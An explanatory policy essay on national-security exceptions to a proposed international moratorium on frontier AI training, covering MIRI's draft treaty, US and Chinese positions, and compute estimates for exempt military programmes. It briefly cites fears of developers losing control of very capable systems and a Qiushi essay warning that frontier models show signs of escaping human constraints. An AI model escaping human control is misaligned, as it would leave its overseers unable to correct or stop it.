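# National-security exceptions to a moratorium on frontier AI training

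## What a training moratorium would forbid and what a security exception is

A moratorium on frontier AI training is an agreement between states to stop training AI models above a set size until agreed conditions hold. A security exception is a treaty clause that lets a state do what the treaty otherwise forbids, on grounds of national security. Trade treaties have contained such clauses since the 1940s. Governments negotiating a moratorium would probably ask for one too, because the models it would stop are useful for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons design. No training moratorium is in force as of December 2026, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI is an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

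### How large a training run is

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those numbers. The developer feeds the model data, measures its errors, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this a great many times. Most developers train models in two stages. Pre-training gives the model general abilities from a huge body of text and other data, and post-training adapts it, for example to follow instructions or write software. Running a finished model (inference) does not change the parameters, so it does not count as training.

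The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A single H100 at full speed would need some 32 years for 10^24 FLOP and more than three centuries for 10^25. To finish in weeks or months, developers split the work among thousands of chips, connected by much faster links than inference requires.

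A treaty can regulate those chips more easily than any other part of AI development. They are expensive and specialised, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips inside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so these companies do not control the entire supply.

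States worry about what a model can do, and a FLOP limit is a proxy for that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit capability directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. A fixed FLOP limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^25 when the treaty began. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training as well. A state that exempted its military laboratories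 from the FLOP limit would also have to decide whether they could keep improving their algorithms.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Run above 10^22 FLOP but within the bans | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
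| Cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose the number because no one knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they want a margin to allow for algorithms improving despite the research restrictions. A negotiated treaty might well set higher limits, but the question of exceptions would be much the same.

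The lower limit on post-training deals with models that exist when the agreement enters into force. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, so a treaty can't take them back, but it can stop large modifications. A defence ministry may reach this limit first, because the cheapest way to build a military model is probably to retrain a strong commercial one, and under the draft any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

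Secrecy is a problem even for training runs well below the banned size. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the state must hand in all the training code, give supervised access to all the training data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then approve the run in writing. They may not carry away data or storage devices, and the draft provides for access logs and other safeguards for classified data. Still, an American intelligence agency that wanted to train a model of 10^23 FLOP on intercepted communications would be within the size limit but would have to let a Chinese inspector look at the intercepts. An "exception" can therefore mean permission to train above the limit or permission to train within it in secret, and a state might want only the second.

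The draft agreement exempts clusters smaller than 16 H100s because 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Larger clusters must move to declared facilities within 120 days, and each state must file a register of locations, chip types and quantities and update it at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and may keep running existing models on them. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body under it collects the declarations and coordinates the inspections. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

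### Five routes out of a moratorium

Suppose a defence ministry wants to train a model for cyber operations with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. It has five ways to do so, which differ in what the other parties learn beforehand, who may review the decision and what happens afterwards.

The treaty might not apply to military work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Under a moratorium with the same exclusion, the ministry's training run would not breach the treaty, the ministry would not have to notify anyone, and no treaty body would have standing to ask about the run. The other parties could dispute only whether the project was really military, and they would have little evidence on that.

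A security exception in the narrower sense works case by case. The treaty covers the activity, and a state invokes a clause to justify a particular departure from the treaty's rules. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium and defended them at the World Trade Organization under the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Other governments could see the tariffs and bring a complaint, but a training run is less visible, so a clause for AI would have to require notice explicitly. The wording of an exception determines how much review follows. Some exceptions are self-judging, meaning that only the invoking state may assess whether their conditions hold. The invoking state stays in the treaty, although others may answer with countermeasures or invoke the clause themselves. The MIRI draft contains no case-by-case exception.

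The draft does let a state apply for an exemption. The Coalition Technical Body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe, including runs above 10^24 FLOP under its oversight, unless a Council member vetoes them. A variant of *Article IV*, the draft's article on training, requires a two-thirds vote of the Council instead. Notice and review both come before the run, and the ban stays in place if the request is refused. An offensive cyber model would be hard to justify as a safe activity. Applying also reveals the project to the rival, even if the request is refused.

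Under the draft, a state may withdraw from the treaty entirely if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and no one else reviews that decision. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes if it then pursues superintelligence. These terms are severe on paper but may be hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its weapons programme under United Nations sanctions. It would be much harder to make the United States or China surrender its chips.

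The last route is to train in secret, so that review begins only if somebody finds out. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection in North Korea after governments passed it intelligence about undeclared plutonium, and North Korea refused. The MIRI draft relies on similar sources, protects whistleblowers, and gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site once the Council has approved an inspection. A confirmed breach can lead to closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or an attack on the data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those of around 1,000.

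These routes affect one another. A broad military exclusion makes it safer for a state to breach the treaty secretly, because if its hidden data centre is discovered, it can declare the site military and claim that the treaty never covered it. But if the treaty closes every lawful route, a government that feels it must train will either leave or cheat. A drafter has to decide which of the five routes should be easiest for a worried government, probably one where the other parties at least hear about the run.

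### Why security is the hardest ground for an exception

A company and an army that run the same code on the same data for the same number of steps get the same model. The main fear behind the MIRI draft is that developers will lose control of a very capable system, and that danger is no smaller when a defence ministry does the training. It might even be greater, since secrecy keeps outside researchers from checking the model and the ministry may be training it to attack. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of AI by terrorists. For those purposes it matters a good deal who trains the model, because a well-guarded model that never leaves a military network would do less damage than a public one.

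Governments resist outside judgement on security more than on almost anything else. The evidence for a threat is often secret, and showing it to a tribunal might expose the state's sources. The state would also bear the consequences if the tribunal got it wrong. Even the MIRI draft, which is strict nearly everywhere else, lets each state decide when its supreme interests are in jeopardy and allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive facilities.

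One serious argument for an exception is that a state that keeps to a limit while its rival trains in secret could end up far behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips. A government that found out late about cheating might have little time to respond, and an exception would let it respond without destroying the agreement. An exception could also help with defence. AI that finds flaws in software can help to repair them, and Scher and colleagues accept that attackers may get such tools before defenders have secured critical infrastructure. The draft would let a state keep using its existing models for that work, but those models would become outdated as anyone outside the treaty kept improving theirs.

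The argument from defence seems stronger than the argument from suspicion. Rivals always suspect each other to some degree, so states could invoke an exception based on suspicion alone from the first day, and each exempt training run would give the other side new grounds for its own. Proof of cheating would be a better trigger. Even with such proof, the draft does not give the injured state a right to train in response. It instead provides for inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against the cheater. It is doubtful that a great power would accept that remedy against another great power.

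No state has yet accepted a binding limit on the size of a training run, and the current debate is about much weaker measures. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea without working out details, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China, and according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach. Later that month 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, asking states to explore an international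 institution that could set standards and enable verification. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, which contains commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and mechanisms to shut models down, including during training, but no cap on training. The United States and China signed neither text, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that Google and Meta also did not sign the Paris declaration.

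## What the United States and China would refuse to give up

Neither the United States nor China has said publicly whether a limit on AI training should cover military models. Both have published a good deal about military AI, and a negotiator can infer some of what they would insist on from it. But most of those documents are not about training, and it is easy to read too much into them.

### Use, control, training and inspection

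A limit on military use restricts what soldiers and spies may do with a finished model, for example by barring them from mass surveillance of their own citizens. Human control of weapons means a person decides whether to fire. A training limit, such as the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, determines which models may be trained. Inspection rules determine whether foreigners may enter a military data centre to check compliance.

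A government can accept any one of these and refuse the rest. A military could promise that an officer will approve every strike and still use 10^27 FLOP to train a model to advise that officer. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 as revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not limit the size of the model that guides the weapon. A state could also accept a training limit but keep inspectors out of its military sites. That might damage a moratorium as much as an open demand for an exception, because the other side could not tell whether the state was keeping to the limit.

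When two governments report on the same meeting, the wording shows who is committed. "The two sides agree" commits both, "President Xi said" commits only China, and a minister's television interview barely commits either government. A government's silence on an issue is weak evidence of what it would refuse to give up, because a government that expects to negotiate has a reason to keep its demands private.

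### American documents

The fullest American statement on the subject, though no longer current, is the national security memorandum on AI that President Biden signed in October 2024. It told the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy to adopt the most capable models faster. When those agencies built or renovated computing facilities, they had to consider whether large-scale AI would help their mission and, where appropriate, design the facilities for it. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing humans from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration thus set its own limits on use, including a rule on human control, while planning for more government computing.

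Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 kept the ambition of earlier policy but dropped much of its caution. He ordered the Pentagon to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to its AI contracts within 180 days. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment (models not quite doing what their makers intend), which is roughly the opposite of the judgement behind the case for a moratorium.

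The contract clause led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon already used on classified networks. Anthropic would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

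The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is limited evidence of how the United States would respond to a moratorium, because it did not concern the size of training runs and the Pentagon objected mainly to a private supplier setting the limits. A treaty approved by the Senate would be part of American law, so "any lawful use" would mean any use the treaty allowed. Still, the department clearly dislikes giving anyone else a veto. The MIRI draft would let a Chinese inspector refuse to approve a training run, which is a much stronger veto than Anthropic ever had.

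On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control: monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole process. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it leaves room for later laws, and Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

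The accord comes closer than any other American text to regulating training, because monitoring begins during the run. But it sets no limit on size, and its commitments apply to companies, not the armed forces. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Mahmood (2026) criticises the accord for also ignoring autonomous weapons.

The Washington Examiner reported that, five days after the signing, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. An intelligence chief may well be sympathetic to arguments for secrecy. But Clayton's agencies would have to find any hidden Chinese data centres, and a wide exception would make that harder.

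In early November 2026, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The administration might still accept a limit that held both countries back and left America ahead, but it would be hard to persuade China to agree.

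### Chinese documents

China's position on military AI has changed less, partly because it is vaguer. In a December 2021 position paper for the United Nations talks on conventional weapons in Geneva, China asked all states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage. None of these requests would limit training. The phrase about absolute advantage is probably aimed at the United States, and it gives China an argument against any deal that preserves an American lead.

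At the Geneva talks in April 2018, China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons very narrowly. Among other conditions, a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once it had started, and few armies would want a weapon like that. This is a discouraging precedent for a moratorium on training, which is a form of development.

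In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's government listed AI, outer space and cyberspace among the fields that need new international rules. On nuclear weapons, it repeated an old demand that the two states with the largest arsenals cut theirs first. Beijing has long refused three-way nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller. If Chinese negotiators applied this reasoning to AI, they would ask the state with more chips to give up more.

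China's civilian proposals are more ambitious. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It has also pressed for shared safety standards and for developing countries' access to the technology. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, suggested that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The reported remarks do not propose limits on training or mention armed forces.

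*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, was much darker in tone. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence of what the Party is willing to have discussed, but it does not commit the government or the People's Liberation Army to anything.

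Chinese officials also fear AI for more than one reason. According to Mahmood, China's spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens the Party's rule and political stability. A government worried mainly about that might see no harm in the army training its own model.

Any Chinese promise about military training would also have to deal with military-civil fusion, the state policy of sharing technology between civilian firms, universities and the armed forces. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and the government applied it to AI in its 2017 development plan. In one small example, Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a civilian model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, for military intelligence work. They retrained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue instead of pre-training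 a large model themselves.

This makes it hard to say which Chinese training runs are military. If the treaty exempted the army, a commercial laboratory could claim the exemption whenever the army was a likely customer. Without an exemption, a nominally civilian run within the limit could still produce the army's next model. The United States has a similar problem, though on a different legal basis. Under Hegseth's strategy the Pentagon adopts new commercial models within a month, so an American company's ordinary training run also helps supply the military. In both countries the most clearly military step is post-training on secret data, and it is a reasonable guess that both armies would be least willing to give that up.

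### What the two governments have agreed, and who says so

The two governments have one written understanding on military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. The understanding covers only that decision and does not require either state to let anyone verify its compliance.

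In February 2026, the United States and China did not sign a non-binding declaration on military AI covering human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The declaration came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, where 35 of the 85 states present signed. Both countries had backed the text of the first summit, held in the Netherlands in 2023, but only the United States backed the second, in 2024. The 2026 declaration contains no training limit or inspections, so refusing to sign it does not show that either country would reject those measures. It does suggest that the two governments now do not want even non-binding multilateral language on military AI.

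They have been more willing to set up talks. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington and while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, their officials held a dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as their first, but Biden's officials had held a round in Geneva in May 2024. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) and the White House fact sheet both list a continuing AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained what kind of incident would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

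Both governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the Chinese list, this is a separate agreement between the two militaries that does not mention AI. The incident channel might help in a crisis over a suspected training run, but it does not limit anyone's training.

Xi went a little further in the talks themselves. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he insisted on human control of AI and wanted the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The last phrase is probably a complaint about American export controls on chips. It would also be an awkward principle for a treaty with inspections, because the purpose of inspections is to guard against the other side.

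The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced the boldest claim of the talks, but it is also the least documented. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "major military actions" and then of launching a "major military operation", which are very different promises from the first and from each other. Under the last one, a machine could choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation to begin.

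The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's Russian-language version, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), contains a sentence about preventing AI risks and ensuring that AI always stays under human control, without mentioning the military. Xinhua attributes that sentence to Xi alone, but its English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses "the two sides agreed" to describe a plan to improve relations. Xinhua would probably have used the same verb for a firm joint commitment on AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump also said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

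None of the points below concerns the training of military models or the inspection of military sites.

| Point | Who put it on record | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments, in writing | Human control |
| REAIM declaration (February 2026) | 35 other states, in writing | Military use and human control |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing | Communication |
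| Military crisis communications (September 2026) | Both governments | Communication |
| AI always under human control (November 2026) | China, in writing, as Xi's words | AI in general |
| Humans involved in major military operations (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | Human control |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump, in spoken remarks | Unspecified |

### Whether both would demand an exception

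The best evidence that the United States and China would refuse to give up a national-security exception is that they already support AI agreements that exclude military uses. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both resolutions apply only to the "non-military domain", and each government co-sponsored the other's. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which excludes national defence and does not oblige its parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. The United States has also long held that each state may decide for itself when the security exceptions in trade law apply to its actions.

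Those texts could leave the military out and still serve their purpose, though, because they deal with matters such as discrimination, privacy and access to technology. A military exemption could defeat the purpose of a moratorium, so a moratorium may not include one.

The main counterargument is that each government fears its rival's superintelligence more than it values its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sooner sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI than let it succeed. If so, two such states might prefer a treaty that bans frontier AI training for everyone, including their militaries, to one that exempts both militaries.

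A simple calculation shows when this would hold. Suppose a government values its own military training programme at *v* and puts the harm from its rival's programme at *h*. If an exception lets both sides train, the government gets *v* − *h*. If the treaty has no exception and the government complies, it gives up *v*, but it still suffers *h* if the rival trains in secret without being caught. Call the probability of that *p*. The expected result is then −*ph*, and the government should prefer the treaty without an exception when

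*v* < (1 − *p*)*h*.

So if a government's own programme would benefit it half as much as the rival's would hurt it, the government should give up the exception only if it thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below one half. A state can sincerely fear its rival's AI and still demand an exception because it does not trust the inspections. The calculation leaves out a good deal, including that a hidden programme would probably be smaller than an open one, which favours the treaty. Nobody knows *p* precisely, and the value of *v* is also disputed. Anyone who accepts the warning in the *Qiushi* essay should also worry about losing control of their own army's system, and might make *v* negative. Hegseth's strategy implies that the Pentagon puts it well above zero.

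The public evidence only partly fits the fear argument. Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave America far behind is what we would expect from a government that worries most about its rival. But Bessent, who had the same worry, favored the opposite policy of keeping American laboratories ahead. On the Chinese side, the essay and the spy chief's warning show that fear of AI has reached the top of the system, but not that this fear would make the army stop training AI.

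Both governments would probably ask for some exception. The evidence is stronger for the United States, and includes a current Pentagon strategy and several signed texts. For China, this is mostly an inference from the 2018 distinction between use and development and from UN texts that leave out the military. Neither government has said it would refuse a moratorium without an exception. They might also start with a fairly modest demand, such as secrecy for post-training within the limit.

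### The problem of second place

China would also object that a moratorium, with or without an exception, would preserve the American lead. Mahmood puts China's own production of AI computing power at around 4 per cent of the American level, says most of China's capacity comes from smuggled or remotely rented American chips, and cites estimates that its laboratories are six to twelve months behind. If both countries stopped training, the United States would still have better models and far more chips to run them on.

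Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. They propose a mutual deal, with the United States using the threat of throttling China as leverage. Official Chinese language is at least consistent with their view of China's position. After the September summit, Wang Yi defined fairness between the two countries partly as "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and reciprocity as neither side standing above the other, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was describing relations in general, not AI, but his wording is close to that of the 2021 paper on military AI.

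Mahmood reports that some American policymakers want to extend the lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate, in the hope that China will settle early to avoid worse terms later. The administration tightened its chip controls again in November, including on Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". The pressure might persuade China to negotiate sooner, but it would also require China to accept being further behind and give it more reason to hide chips.

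Mahmood claims that strategic arms control has worked only between equals, or when the weaker side decided that it could not win the competition and should lock in its disadvantage. The later nuclear treaties, from SALT II to New START, set equal ceilings, but two earlier agreements did not. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States each received, and it gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. In 1972, the SALT I agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and warheads. States sometimes accept unequal terms, particularly when they are ahead on another measure, but Japan's withdrawal suggests that such terms may not last.

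A wide exception that let each military train as much as its own chips allow would most help the side with more and better chips, leaving China further behind. Beijing might therefore prefer no exception, or one with the same fixed ceiling in FLOP for both sides. Washington would probably like a fixed ceiling less, because it would cancel much of the advantage that American chips provide. China could also ask for an exception that lets it train up to the American level and then stop, but this would look the same as racing to Washington, at least until China stopped.

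## How much an exempt military programme could train

A clause that exempts military training could let through a run three times the limit or three thousand times the limit, depending on how many chips the military has and how long it uses them. A negotiator can estimate the size with one multiplication:

training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, exchange results with one another or sit idle after a fault. Analysts usually assume 30 to 50 per cent, and the figures below use 40.

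An exempt programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second at 40 per cent utilisation. It would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 70 hours and reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP after 90 days.

| H100-equivalents | Price of the chips (2025) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP after 90 days | Multiple of the limit |
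| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 29 days | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 70 hours | 3 × 10^25 | 31 |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 7 hours | 3 × 10^26 | 310 |

These totals could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and some developers now train at 8-bit. Ninety days is also fairly short for a training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, assumes in its forecasts that runs last two to nine months. In nine months, 10,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations. A clause that capped the number of chips but not the length of the run would therefore not limit the total computation.

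The chip count is the number a rival is least likely to know. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that states might already keep many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and might stockpile more if they expect a ban.

### Known models and known data centres

Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26. In 90 days, a programme with 1,000 chips could therefore come close to DeepSeek-R1's total, and one with 10,000 could pass GPT-4's. Matching Grok 4 in that time would take about 160,000 chips. The leading models of late 2026 may well have been trained with more compute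 than Grok 4, but their developers rarely publish the figures.

A ministry could rent computing power instead of building a data centre. Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates put Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a military programme that used 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than one per cent of the site. If the whole site were used for one exempt run for 90 days, the run would total about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is an upper bound, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a site often has many users and runs many jobs at once.

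China's known sites are smaller but could still easily exceed the limit. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, enough for 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period. If exempt runs had no ceiling, a single site in either country could exceed the draft's limit hundreds of times over, and the largest American site could do about eight times as much as Zhangbei.

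The formula can be checked against a published estimate. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many such runs the largest site of December 2025 could complete in a month. Epoch AI's table lists that site at about 370,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives 19 runs, compared with Lee's figure of more than 20.

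### What better algorithms add

The FLOP total understates what an exempt programme could do in later years, because algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years can achieve what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP at the start. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP that 10,000 chips perform in 90 days would be equivalent to about 9 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^26 after two and 8.3 × 10^26 after three. By the third year, the programme would have passed the equivalent of Grok 4's training run without buying any new chips.

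The programme would also need fewer chips each year to match a given model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

The threefold rate is uncertain, and several newer estimates are much higher. Anson Ho and colleagues published it in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pre-training. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that reached it with the least computation. He found a yearly improvement of 16 to 60 times, depending on how he averaged the lines. He forecast an improvement of about 20 times for the following year, with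 an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Ho, now at Epoch AI, gave a best guess of about 10 times per year in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

Other estimates are closer to the old one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models, as opposed to training them, improves about threefold a year. This is based on the prices of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one estimate of that kind with three for training and gets about 2.5 times a year.

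| Yearly gain | Source | Worth of a 3 × 10^25 run after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | Tadepalli | 8 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 9 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | Ho, at Epoch AI | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^28 |
| 20 times | MIRI | 6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^29 |

I would not put much weight on the bottom right of that table, since nobody knows whether such rates can last three years.

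There is also good reason to think that a programme with a fixed FLOP allowance would improve more slowly than the historical rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Ho reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from scaling up, a programme that could not scale up would miss it. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to a run of 10^24 or more is a very uncertain extrapolation.

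Better data can improve the results of a training run of a fixed size, and the evidence for this is easier to see. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho derives a twofold to fivefold gain per year from comparisons like this one.

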